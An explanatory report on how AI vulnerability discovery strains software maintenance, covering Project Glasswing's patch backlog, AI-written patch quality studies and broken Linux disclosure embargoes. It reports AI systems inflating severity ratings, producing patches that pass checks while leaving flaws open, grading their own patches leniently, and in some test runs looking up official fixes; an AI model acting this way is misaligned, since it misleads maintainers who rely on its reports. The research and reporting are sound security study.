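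Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of old code would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry proposed using AI to translate the most important open-source libraries cheaply, and DARPA has a programme called TRACTOR for converting C into Rust. In the work *SoK* surveys, language models had translated at most a few thousand lines at a time into safe Rust. SafeLibs appears to have gone well beyond that, with the results just described.

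According to Slashdot's *Rust Will Save Linux From AI, Says Greg Kroah-Hartman*, Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman expects more and more new drivers and subsystems to use Rust, which catches common C mistakes before a human reviewer sees the code. But he doesn't want to rewrite the whole kernel, and he calls Rust "not a silver bullet". This fits the evidence in *SoK*, which finds that the strong results for memory-safe languages concern new code, while severe decade-old bugs are surfacing several times more often than before.

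### Flaws in AI-written code

Weston wants engineers to use their productivity gains from AI to make software safer, but they could use them to write more software instead. In his April 2026 essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Bruce Schneier judged, without offering measurements, that the programs AI writes on request are "generally filled with vulnerabilities". He attributed this partly to the models writing insecure code and partly to the people requesting it not understanding security.

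Bajaj and colleagues cite one study that does, *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2025), by Yujia Fu and colleagues. Fu's team collected 733 pieces of code from public projects whose developers had credited an AI assistant. Automated checkers flagged security weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python pieces and 24.2% of the JavaScript ones. Such checkers raise false alarms and miss many weaknesses, and a flagged weakness is not always exploitable. The assistants are also several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to code written in December 2026.

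SafeLibs is more recent, with GPT models from April 2026, and in one way more discouraging. Several old flaws per library came back even though the agents had descriptions of them and instructions to avoid them. But the test was hard, because every library had a record of past flaws and the search was targeted at them. Bajaj and colleagues also found that rewrites by people were similarly susceptible. The experiment therefore shows that AI-written code is not free of flaws, but gives little reason to think it is worse than what a human team would have produced. Some of the flagged flaws may also not be real, since most of the agents' suspicions in the same paper's work on Windows drivers were false.

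Neither study measures the inflow of flaws, which is the number of flaws per line multiplied by the number of lines of new code. Bajaj and colleagues write that AI is generating new code at "an unprecedented rate", but give no figure. If a company ships twice as much code with half as many flaws per line, its customers receive as many new flaws as before.

### Review before release

Readers of the Linux news site LWN had discussed the ESET author's premise months earlier, on 31 March 2026, in the comments under LWN's *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026). One reader argued that if anyone can point an AI agent at a project and find vulnerabilities, the developers can do so first by running it for a few hours before each release. Another agreed that they can but said that some won't, because some developers dislike the tools and small projects lack the time to deal with them, while attackers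 will use them regardless. The calendar library's maintainer could easily be one of the developers who never run such a check.

A member of the kernel's security list wrote in the same discussion that the list used to receive two or three reports a week, but by early 2026 was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. He suspected that people were now reporting bugs faster than programmers were writing them, so the list might be "purging a long backlog". Another reader answered that this depends on giving new code the same scrutiny before merging it, and pointed to Sashiko, an AI review system. Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory management code, was trying to require Sashiko reviews for changes to it.

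Some flaws seem easy for such a system to catch. Bajaj and colleagues describe one in the core of Apple's operating systems, which shipped in September 2023 and lasted until March 2026. According to a comment in the code, a storage area should be reused if it was large enough, but the next line tested for the opposite. A model found this flaw by reading the code, and could presumably have found it before release. The team also found a flaw in the kernel's networking code that would have been much harder to catch. It appears only when two distant parts of the program run at nearly the same moment, and the team found it by having an AI agent direct a fuzzer.

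That second flaw entered the kernel in January 2022 and remained there until March 2026. Because flaws can last that long, direct evidence on whether fewer are being introduced will be slow to arrive. Code that passed through Sashiko in the spring of 2026 may look clean in December only because nobody has found its flaws yet. Kernel fixes usually identify the change that introduced the bug, so in a few years someone could compare parts of the kernel that required AI review with parts that didn't. Until then, the case that fewer flaws are being introduced rests on what the tools can find and on the security list member's suspicion.

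Echo's test suggests that a single pass won't be enough. If a model has a one-in-six chance of finding a given flaw, as estimated from that test, a developer who runs one model before release leaves five-sixths of the flaws in place, and an attacker with a different model will mostly find flaws that the developer's model missed. Developers do have an advantage over outsiders because they know what their program is supposed to do. In Anthropic's benchmark of logic bugs, giving a reviewing agent that knowledge nearly doubled the number of bugs it found.

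### Quality against volume

In the invented example of 800 new flaws a year, if 70% are memory errors, a memory-safe language prevents all of those, and review before release catches half of the rest, 120 new flaws a year would remain.

| Amount of new code | Flaws a year, written as before | In a memory-safe language | Memory-safe and reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 800 | 240 | 120 |
| 3 times as much | 2,400 | 720 | 360 |
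| 5 times as much | 4,000 | 1,200 | 600 |
| 10 times as much | 8,000 | 2,400 | 1,200 |

Switching to a memory-safe language alone keeps the number of new flaws below its old level until developers write about 3.3 times as much code. Adding review raises that limit to nearly seven times. A web application in Python, which is already memory-safe, gains nothing from a change of language, and halving its flaws through review offsets only a doubling of the code.

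More flaws in new code won't necessarily lead to more disclosures or more harm, because much of that code will never leave the organisation that requested it. Schneier points out that outside attackers can't download and study a program made for one office, and that its flaws disappear if the office deletes it after a week. He expects new software to favour defenders eventually, if AI learns to write secure code reliably. But he also expects many of these single-office programs to stay on networks for years. If a hospital clerk has an AI write a small tool for moving appointments between two systems, the tool may still be running long after the clerk has left. When somebody finds a flaw in it, there will be no maintainer to contact and no CVE.

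## Whether repairs can keep pace with reports

Nobody will repair the clerk's forgotten tool, even if an AI system finds every flaw in it. The hopeful argument treats such programs as exceptions. Like the earlier model, it rests on the assumption that, for most software, a maintainer or supplier fixes the flaws that searchers find. For open-source software, the evidence up to November 2026 mostly goes against that assumption.

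### From a report to a released patch

Suppose the maintainer of the calendar library opens an AI-written report about the unchecked title length. He first has to check whether somebody else has already reported it. Then he has to decide whether it is a vulnerability. If every program that includes the library already rejects overlong titles, no outsider can trigger the flaw and he can treat it as an ordinary bug. Otherwise he reproduces the crash, judges how serious it is, writes a patch and tests it. He may have to adapt the patch to two or three older versions that mail programs still use. Finally he releases the new versions with an advisory that tells users what the problem is and which versions have it.

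AI tools can do much of the sorting. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes removing duplicates as the easiest part, since even simple AI tools do well at comparing a new report with the open ones. Judging severity is harder, and without guidance the models rated everything as critical. The projects' own documentation helped most, but someone who knows the project has to write it. For example, the security notes of PyCA, a group that maintains encryption software for Python, greatly reduced false alarms.

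Choosing a repair can take knowledge that nobody wrote down. Suppose one old mail program always overstates the length of an invitation's title by one character, and the maintainer has allowed this since a user complained in 2014. An AI system might write a patch that rejects any invitation with a wrong title length. The library would stop crashing and pass all its tests, but people who receive invitations from the old mail program could no longer open them.

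### A limit of 2,000 repairs a year

In the earlier example, AI raises discoveries from 800 flaws a year to 6,400, and then discoveries fall. Suppose that maintainers can repair 2,000 flaws a year, two and a half times as many as they needed to before AI, and that searchers never report the same flaw twice.

| Year with AI | Found | Repaired | Found but unrepaired at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
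| 1 | 6,400 | 2,000 | 4,400 |
| 2 | 4,160 | 2,000 | 6,560 |
| 3 | 2,816 | 2,000 | 7,376 |
| 4 | 2,010 | 2,000 | 7,386 |
| 5 | 1,526 | 2,000 | 6,912 |
| 8 | 957 | 2,000 | 4,165 |
| 11 | 834 | 2,000 | 749 |

The backlog peaks at about 7,400 in the fourth year, and maintainers clear it only in the twelfth.

The wait depends on how many repairs maintainers have left over after dealing with new flaws. Searchers eventually reduce the undiscovered stock from 16,000 to 2,000, so they find 14,000 more flaws than programmers add. Maintainers make 2,000 repairs a year, of which 800 offset the flaws added by new code. The other 1,200 a year clear the 14,000 in 11.7 years. If maintainers could make only 1,000 repairs a year, they would have 200 left over and need 70 years. At 4,000 a year, they would finish in the fourth year.

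Failed patches use up the same spare capacity. If one patch in five fails and the flaw goes back into the queue, 2,000 patches repair only 1,600 flaws. That leaves 800 spare repairs a year instead of 1,200, and the wait rises to 17.5 years.

A backlog of 7,400 would be less alarming if maintainers repaired the most dangerous flaws first. If one flaw in five is serious, searchers find 1,280 serious flaws in the first year, and maintainers can repair them all that year while the minor ones wait. But this works only if someone can reliably tell maintainers which flaws are serious.

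### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of such a backlog in real software. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partner organisations searched their own software for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview while Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, the company had reported 530 flaws of high or critical severity to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of that severity.

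Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, and Help Net Security preserved the May figures for flaws of every severity from Anthropic's public dashboard. Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard on 2 November.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
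| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over that period, Anthropic sent roughly 21 reports a day and learned of about three patches a day.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the gap, one of which was that most of the usual 90 days before publication still remained. By November that reason was weaker, because every flaw in the May total was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those 1,596 flaws, 60% of the flaws would still have been open.

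Anthropic also suspected that it was missing some patches, because maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it. Its records do look unreliable. When the project was nearly five months old, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's dashboard with its ledger of individual findings and found 421 patched flaws on the dashboard but 202 in the ledger (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Bruce Schneier had already complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic would not release details. Still, Anthropic would have to have missed about 1,900 patches for even half of the flaws reported by November to have been fixed.

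CVE numbers are a worse guide to repairs than Anthropic's own count. VulnCheck found in a report on the first half of 2026 that only 126 of more than 23,000 Glasswing findings had led to published CVEs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). The number was low partly because most of the findings had never reached a maintainer, and partly because many projects publish an advisory on the code-hosting site GitHub instead of requesting a CVE. By November, Anthropic listed 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub advisories.

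The third reason, that maintainers had too much to do, is the most convincing. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly so that they had time to design patches. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. This is probably too low, because the project was only about six weeks old and flaws that take longer than that to patch could not yet have been included.

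Many findings were delayed before they reached any maintainer. Anthropic pays six outside firms to reproduce its findings and write reports, and it says this human review is the step that limits the pace. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 findings had gone to maintainers by that route. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Those maintainers have to identify the false alarms themselves. The delays also waste work. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

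The ledger also suggests that maintainers shouldn't rely on a model's severity ratings to decide what to fix first. Garrity reports that among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If nearly every finding is rated urgent, the ratings don't help a maintainer choose. The outside firms rate severity better because they reassess each flaw, but these are the firms that can't keep up.

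Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, over twenty times as many as open-source maintainers had patched through Glasswing by then. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies fixing their own software, without volunteers or coordinated disclosure. Such companies can also assign many developers to the work. Firefox's 271 fixes took over 100 developers roughly two months, according to pancake, the radare2 maintainer.

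### Better reports and more work

The download tool cURL shows how the change in report quality affected a small team. In February 2026 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, gave a talk about the many low-quality reports he was receiving, although he had also seen AI tools find flaws that other tools had missed (Brockmeier 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). By early April the worthless reports were giving way to what he called a "plain security report tsunami" (quoted in Willison 2026), and he was spending hours a day on it.

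Stenberg's post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), from later that month, says the problem of worthless reports is over. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than before AI. In May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Willison quotes Stenberg as writing that he was working more than ever and that his wife had voiced concerns about his hours for the first time.

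ISRG's Josh Aas wrote that most reports now point to a real bug, but not every bug is a vulnerability. About five in six reports to cURL did not describe a vulnerability. At one report a day, the team confirms about one vulnerability a week and reads six other long, detailed reports. More of those six now describe ordinary bugs, which also need fixing.

More accurate reports can mean more work for maintainers, who have to repair real bugs but can discard false reports after checking them. Suppose it takes an hour to check a report and another ten to repair a real bug. A hundred reports take 150 hours if five are real and 900 hours if eighty are.

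The Linux kernel has far more developers than cURL, but its private security list also ran into trouble. On 17 May the project's leader, Linus Torvalds, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to *Linus Does Not Want Your AI Vibes in security@kernel.org* (2026). He especially blamed duplicate reports from different people finding the same flaws with the same tools. Maintainers spent their time forwarding reports or explaining that someone had fixed the bug a week earlier.

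The kernel attracts so many searchers that duplicate reports pile up even if separate searches find mostly different flaws, as three models did in Echo's test. If thirty people search the kernel and each has a one-in-six chance of finding a given flaw, an average of five will report it. Many of the reports also went to the wrong place. According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, most bugs sent to the security team are regular bugs that people misclassified because they didn't know which attacks the kernel is meant to withstand.

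By July, networking developers were the hardest hit by vulnerability reports (Kroah-Hartman, 2026, *LLMs and the kernel security process*). Greg Kroah-Hartman, who is on the kernel's security team, nevertheless said, "For the kernel, we can handle it," because the kernel's team is large and widely distributed (quoted on the link blog skybrian-links.exe.xyz). He wanted help for other open-source projects.

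Kernel developers have also removed some flaws by deleting the code that contains them. Earlier in 2026 they deleted old drivers and all the code supporting ISDN, a digital telephone standard from the 1980s. TechSpot reports that the deleted code had contained dozens of CVEs. Deleting a component takes much less work than fixing its flaws one at a time, but developers can only do this with code that hardly anyone still uses.

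### Whether AI can write the repairs

If maintainers are short of time, the obvious remedy is to have the models write the patches too. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet), a study for the password manager company 1Password, tested how well this works. F.L.A.W.E.D. stands for "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects".

The researchers chose six severe flaws that were disclosed between late March and mid-May 2026 in open-source software, including the Chrome browser, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. Keith Hoodlet, one of the researchers, told Bressers (2026) in the interview *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* that they chose recent flaws because a model may simply remember the official fix for an older one from its training. Academic studies often use flaws that are six to eighteen months old. The researchers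 also required flaws whose official fix changed several parts of the program.

The researchers tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in three modes: writing one patch without revising it, revising a patch with the help of an automatic check, and exploring the code freely. For each flaw they wrote nine sets of instructions, some of which were wrong about the cause or the repair. They ran every combination twenty times, for 6,480 patches in total, and discarded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

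1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the remaining 6,080 patches. Besides the 26% that Forrester reported as clean repairs, 20.1% closed the flaw but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input along with malicious input. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or did both.

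More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the known route to a weakness but left the weakness in place. If fragile patches were equally common in both groups, only about 17% of all patches were complete, clean and solid.

The quality of the models' patches depended heavily on the information people provided. With correct information and guidance, 31% of patches were clean repairs, but with wrong information about the cause or the repair, only 15% were. An inaccurate report can therefore lead to a worse patch as well as waste a maintainer's time.

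The patches were cheap, at $2.11 per attempt with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8, including the automatic checks. If every attempt had an independent 26% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one clean repair 95% of the time, for less than $30. Real attempts aren't independent, though, because some of the six flaws were much harder to repair than others. Someone would also have to recognise the clean repair among seven or eight patches that look equally convincing.

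The researchers tested six deliberately difficult flaws, so their results don't show how often AI would repair an ordinary one. The 26% figure averages results from good and misleading instructions, in proportions the researchers chose, so it doesn't predict the exact rate a real maintainer would get. In an October update, 1Password acknowledged feedback that its constraints may have limited what the tools could do. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* points out that the researchers did not test newer models such as Claude Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol.

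The grading was weak too. The two models graded their own and each other's patches, and their grades matched the researchers' only 65.9% of the time, according to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that draws on figures from the paper. The post also reports that the graders flagged a small counting error in only 24 of the 248 kernel-flaw patches that contained it, so at least in that case the grades made the models look better than they were.

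Human kernel maintainers made that counting error in their first repair of the flaw and corrected it in the next change. In the only other case where the paper examines a human repair, developers of the web server freenginx replaced a proposed patch with one of their own that let outsiders crash the program. Two cases are far too few to establish a failure rate, but they show why the study needed a comparison with human programmers. Without one, it is hard to say whether 26% is worse than a maintainer would manage on the same six flaws.

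A test by Team Atlanta, a group at Georgia Tech, gives a much more favourable result. It used 63 crashes in 24 open-source projects, all caused by flaws planted for a competition. For each crash, an AI agent received the input that caused it and had up to three attempts at a repair, with automatic feedback after each. The best agents correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 (71%), according to Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). An agent from 2025 had repaired 33.

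For a flaw like the unchecked title length, which causes a reproducible crash and can be repaired in a few lines, 71% is probably a better guide than 26%. But about 20% of the best agents' patches that passed every automatic check were wrong, as were about 40% of the weakest agents'. The researchers found this only by reading all 630 patches themselves. The most common mistake was changing what the program normally does, followed by stopping the crash without repairing its cause.

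Many studies would have missed those mistakes. Most studies of AI security patches judge them mainly by whether a known attack stops working or the existing tests still pass, according to *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026). By that standard, the best agents in Team Atlanta's test would have been credited with repairing about 56 of the 63 flaws instead of 45.

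Additional AI tools can catch some of the errors. Team Atlanta had several agents patch the same flaw and asked another model to choose the best patch. In nearly every comparison, this yielded more correct patches than any single agent did, and three agents were usually enough. Tim Jarrett of the security company Veracode told CyberScoop that some automated review will be necessary, preferably by a different tool from the one that wrote the patch. People could then focus on cases where the tools disagree. That would save a lot of time, but mistakes that both tools miss would still get through.

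### How maintainers have received AI-written patches

OpenAI's programme Patch the Planet sends maintainers patches along with bug reports. In June 2026 the company began paying for engineers from Trail of Bits to search open-source projects with its models, check the results and write repairs. Trail of Bits cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers. In the first week they proposed 64 changes to 19 projects, and maintainers accepted 37. Some of these added tests or features rather than repairing flaws.

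OpenAI reports that the engineers reviewed every security issue by hand before passing it on, because the models still produced many false positives. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web programs, wrote the patches themselves and, according to Trail of Bits, merged eight within hours of the private report. So a small project can fix vulnerabilities very quickly when it receives a few well-checked findings and its maintainers happen to be available.

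By November the programme covered 72 codebases and had reported 2,055 issues, according to the counters on Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*. The engineers had written patches for 679 of those issues. Maintainers had accepted 472 and were still considering the other 207, so either they had rejected none or the counters don't include rejections.

Maintainers had accepted repairs for 23% of the reported issues, nearly twice Glasswing's 12%. Sending a patch with the report plausibly helps, although the two programmes don't count quite the same things. But no one had yet written a patch for 1,376 issues, or 67%, even though this programme has professional engineers and OpenAI's models to do that work.

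Trail of Bits quotes maintainers who were pleased. One wrote that the patches "only needed minor tweaks on our side", and another that it would take a while to get through all the findings. The company chose these comments for a page that invites other projects to apply, so they are weak evidence of how maintainers felt in general. But the comments do suggest that some maintainers welcome AI-written patches if an expert has checked them first.

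Kernel developers have had mixed experiences with less carefully checked patches. In his May complaint about the security list, Torvalds asked people who find bugs with AI to "create a patch too". Little more than a week later, he objected to trivial and badly timed changes, some of which came from AI reviews. They were arriving when developers are supposed to be stabilizing the kernel for release (Tech Newsday's *Linus Torvalds pushes back as AI-driven code submissions flood Linux kernel* (2026)). Both positions were reasonable, because a patch saves the maintainer from writing one, but somebody still has to read it, and every late change can break something.

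Kroah-Hartman tried an AI tool himself with what he called "a really stupid prompt", and it returned 60 problems and 60 fixes. About a third of the fixes were wrong, which is within the range that Team Atlanta found. Getting about 40 good fixes for almost no effort is impressive, but a maintainer has to review all 60 to find them.

The most encouraging case is radare2. Its only maintainer, pancake, works on it as a hobby, and its rules call for fixing and disclosing any known vulnerability within 24 hours, which was impossible with 372 reports. His employer, NowSecure, let him spend a couple of weeks on them, and he fixed about 200 in four days using three coding agents. He writes that the patches that came with the reports often needed reworking because they treated a symptom, ignored a design decision or left the same mistake in nearby code. He knows the program better than anyone and could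 review the changes during working hours.

If many maintainers could work at that speed, the Glasswing backlog would shrink quickly. ISRG's Aas expects projects with the means and motivation to greatly reduce their existing flaws by the end of 2026, "maybe by as much as 95%?" He expects the vast majority of projects without the means or motivation to remain extremely vulnerable, and thinks developers' time is one of the things they lack.

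In August, Anthropic announced $35 million for open-source security, part of it for patching flaws in widely used projects. TNW (2026) reports that the money takes the form of credits. The calendar library's maintainer could use credits to have a model draft a hundred patches, but he would still have to review them himself in the evenings, without an employer to give him two weeks off for it.

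## Disclosure, updates and the time left to attackers

As the hospital's case showed, a patch protects only the machines that install it, and its release can help attackers find the rest. Even without the researcher's published account, anyone can compare the two versions of the calendar library and see that only the new one checks the length of the title.

The sixth premise of the hopeful argument is that updates reach machines before attackers have a working exploit. This depends on three intervals: the time from discovery to fix, from fix to installation, and from publication to the first attack. In the invented case, the first interval ran from March to May and the second from May to August. The third began in May, when the researcher published her account, and the hospital is protected only if the first attack comes after it installs the fix in August. If a criminal had found the flaw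 in 2019 and used it then, the first attack would have come before publication.

### Measurements of the three intervals

The time from discovery to fix varies widely. The LWN user wtarreau, a member of the Linux kernel's security list, wrote that kernel developers usually finish a fix within five days. Yet Anthropic knew of no patch for 88% of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers through Project Glasswing by November.

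The best figures on update installation come from a yearly study of data breaches by the telecommunications company Verizon. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026) summarises this year's edition, which covers the twelve months to October 2025. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the more than a billion records of repairs to customers' machines that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. Both sources concern flaws listed in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. An "instance" is one such flaw on one machine.

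| Measure | Previous year | Latest year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time until an organisation has fully patched a flaw | 32 days | 43 days | CyberScoop |
| Share of these flaws that organisations fully repaired | 38% | 26% | CyberScoop |
| Share of instances still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw | 27% | 35% | Abbasi |
| Share of instances repaired before CISA listed the flaw | 16.6% | 12.1% | Abbasi |
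| Total instances | 295.8 million | 527.3 million | Abbasi |

CISA lists a flaw only after confirming that attackers use it. Four weeks after that confirmation, more than a third of the vulnerable instances were still unfixed, and Qualys found that about 9% had no prospect of being fixed soon.

Abbasi reports that the median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at nine days, and that organisations closed more instances than in any earlier year. But the amount of work grew faster. Some of that growth may be because Qualys was monitoring more machines, though this would not explain why the share of instances still open at 28 days rose. Verizon suggested that the data might show a "speed of light" for repair, a limit on any process in which people must assess, schedule and approve each change. Qualys, which sells automated repair, concludes that companies need it.

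Mandiant, Google's incident response business, estimated that the third interval averaged minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attackers began using a flaw an average of one week before its patch came out (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Defenders can still patch some flaws in time when the mean time to exploit is negative. Suppose attackers start on two flaws 60 days before the patch and on three others 20, 25 and 40 days after it. The mean is minus 7 days, yet prompt updating would have protected everyone from three of the five. The mean also leaves out flaws that nobody attacks. Comparing minus 7 days with 43 days therefore does not show that patching is futile.

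All of these measurements cover 2025, before the surge in AI discoveries. They show that the installation of updates was already falling further behind when Microsoft was publishing about a hundred flaws a month instead of a thousand.

### Whether disclosure adds to the danger

The Arizona State team said that people install updates too slowly. According to WeLiveSecurity, it also argued that responsible disclosure was broken even before AI sped up discovery, because "disclosure often creates increased risk". The article includes no figures for this claim and no proposal from the team for replacing responsible disclosure.

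The claim is true of the hospital between May and August. Whether disclosure does harm overall depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose that while the flaw is secret, the hospital has a 1% chance each month of being attacked through it, because somebody else may find it. After publication, the chance rises to 20% a month until the hospital updates. If the hospital takes three months to update, its total chance of being attacked in that time is 49%. If the researcher had kept quiet, the total would have taken five and a half years to reach 49%, but it would have kept rising after that because nobody would ever have repaired the library.

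AI changes both monthly risks. If so many people are searching that a secret flaw carries a 10% monthly risk, keeping it secret for a little over six months is as dangerous as disclosing it and taking three months to patch, which weakens the case for secrecy. But AI may also raise the 20% monthly risk after disclosure by making it easier to turn an advisory into an exploit, and then the delay in patching becomes more dangerous. Either way, the hospital gains most from updating sooner. If it had installed the patch within a month, disclosure would have exposed it to a 20% risk instead of 49%.

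Coordinated disclosure is meant to keep the dangerous period short by having a tested fix ready when the embargo, the agreed period of secrecy, ends. The US government still favours the practice, and CISA and the National Security Agency issued guidance supporting it in July 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *White House launches Gold Eagle AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026). The argument for coordinated disclosure is strongest when an attacker could use the flaw from anywhere on the internet and few other people are likely to find it.

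Several maintainers now doubt that this second condition holds. On 28 April, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, wrote on a mailing list hosted by Openwall that he was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as "trivially discoverable by others" and stop embargoing it. He also explained that his projects already limited secrecy to 90 days, but their processes were still overloaded by the number of reports they had to handle in private (Stanley, 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*).

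One objection in the thread was that AI searches are slow and expensive. If they count as finding flaws "trivially", the word applies to every flaw, because somebody can find any flaw with enough time and money. Stanley ended up with a milder position, writing on Openwall that he would remind colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful about using shared AI services to write fixes or advisories for secret flaws.

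Echo's test supports both sides of that exchange. Different models found mostly different flaws, so one other person searching the calendar library will probably miss a flaw that has been kept secret. So many people search the Linux kernel that somebody else is almost certain to find a secret flaw there. Ninety days of secrecy may therefore still make sense for an obscure library but achieve very little for Linux.

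The kernel's duplicate reports fit this. By March they were arriving daily, wtarreau wrote on LWN, and he expected embargoes to disappear. He also pointed out a drawback that defenders of embargoes tend to overlook. A fix tested only by the reporter and one developer generally needs a second fix, because it causes problems on other people's machines. Another commenter had advised an overwhelmed security team to keep only the most urgent flaws secret and publish the rest without a fix, so that anyone could help repair them. That would spread the work, but attackers would know about each flaw before users had a fix to install.

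Some projects compromise. The team behind HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic between servers, reserves embargoes for critical flaws with no reasonable workaround, which come up about once a year. It then gives selected users two or three days to prepare. The encryption project OpenSSL often announces a few days ahead that a fix is coming, which lets users plan to install it while revealing little to attackers beyond the date.

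### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Two Linux flaws from the spring of 2026 show how secrecy fails. Most people get Linux as a distribution, such as Ubuntu or Debian, whose makers package the kernel with other software and send out updates. A kernel fix therefore has to go through a distribution before it reaches a hospital's server.

Copy Fail was a nine-year-old flaw that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Taeyang Lee discovered it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (2026). The analyst Will Dormann wrote in *so copyfail cve 2026 31431 is a thing* that the security company Theori appears to have told only the Linux kernel developers. Usually, the major Linux distributions would have been told too. The developers fixed the flaw and gave it a CVE number, but this one was, in Dormann's words, buried in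 a flood, because they number almost every fix.

On 29 April a website about the Copy Fail flaw was circulating with a working exploit. That day a message from James (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, listed a kernel version that already contained the fix. But no one had warned the distributions that this fix mattered more than hundreds of others, and they learned how serious the flaw was at the same time as criminals.

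Greg Kroah-Hartman defended the kernel security team's handling of the report. He wrote in the mailing-list thread *CVE-2026-31431* that the team constantly receives reports of flaws that let a local user gain permissions, and that nothing marked this one as special until its finders published their exploit. He told wdormann and alcastronic in an exchange that the team had not received the announcement of the website and the exploit. Asked whether the original report had included a demonstration, he answered in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (2026) that he did not remember, as it was "hundreds, if not thousands, of reports ago".

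He also wrote that the team's role ends once a fix enters the main copy of the kernel. A reply in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* politely disputed this. Its writer accepted that this is the current process but said it is perhaps not the best one, and that people who find flaws already have trouble working out whom to tell. This view seems fairer, because Theori could have warned the distributions and the kernel team could have asked whether anyone had, but neither was clearly responsible for doing so.

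The finder of Dirty Frag did involve the distributions, but one of the flaws still became public early. Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, reported two kernel flaws privately on 29 and 30 April and sent patches for them to the kernel's networking mailing list. On 7 May he gave the details and an exploit to the distributions' private list, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). The plan was to publish on 12 May, according to threatroad's *A Working Root Exploit for Every Major Linux Distribution*. But on 7 May an unrelated person published one of the flaws with an exploit. Kim then published everything, with the distributions' agreement, while one of the flaws still had no patch.

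A person using the name _SiCk broke the embargo. He explained that he had come across the public fix, which others had noticed before him (Jericho, 2026, *vulnerability embargos are dead*). He called his discovery "Copy Fail 2", and people were briefly unsure whether it was a separate flaw from Dirty Frag.

The embargo never covered the fix, which was public. It could hold only if nobody understood the change for nearly two weeks, and it lasted about one. Suppliers of closed software can keep a fix private until the day customers receive it, but open-source developers who discuss changes in public can do so only by preparing the fix in private and losing the benefit of other people's testing.

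Attackers had already exploited both flaws by the time Techzine reviewed the episode in *It's raining Linux vulnerabilities*. Soon after organisations had patched Dirty Frag, researchers announced a related flaw called Fragnesia, whose discoverer credited an AI security tool. Administrators therefore had to install a series of fixes. Techzine still judges the kernel safer for the discoveries, some of which concerned flaws that attackers might have been quietly using for years.

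### Clues before the announcement

_SiCk needed a public fix to work from, but Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the compiler for the programming language OCaml, argues that AI agents can now work from less. In the summer of 2026 he shared a patch for a security problem so that other developers could discuss it. He would usually expect several days of discussion and a repaired version within two weeks. About ten minutes after he shared the patch, his website was receiving requests that tested for the same sort of flaw, according to *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026).

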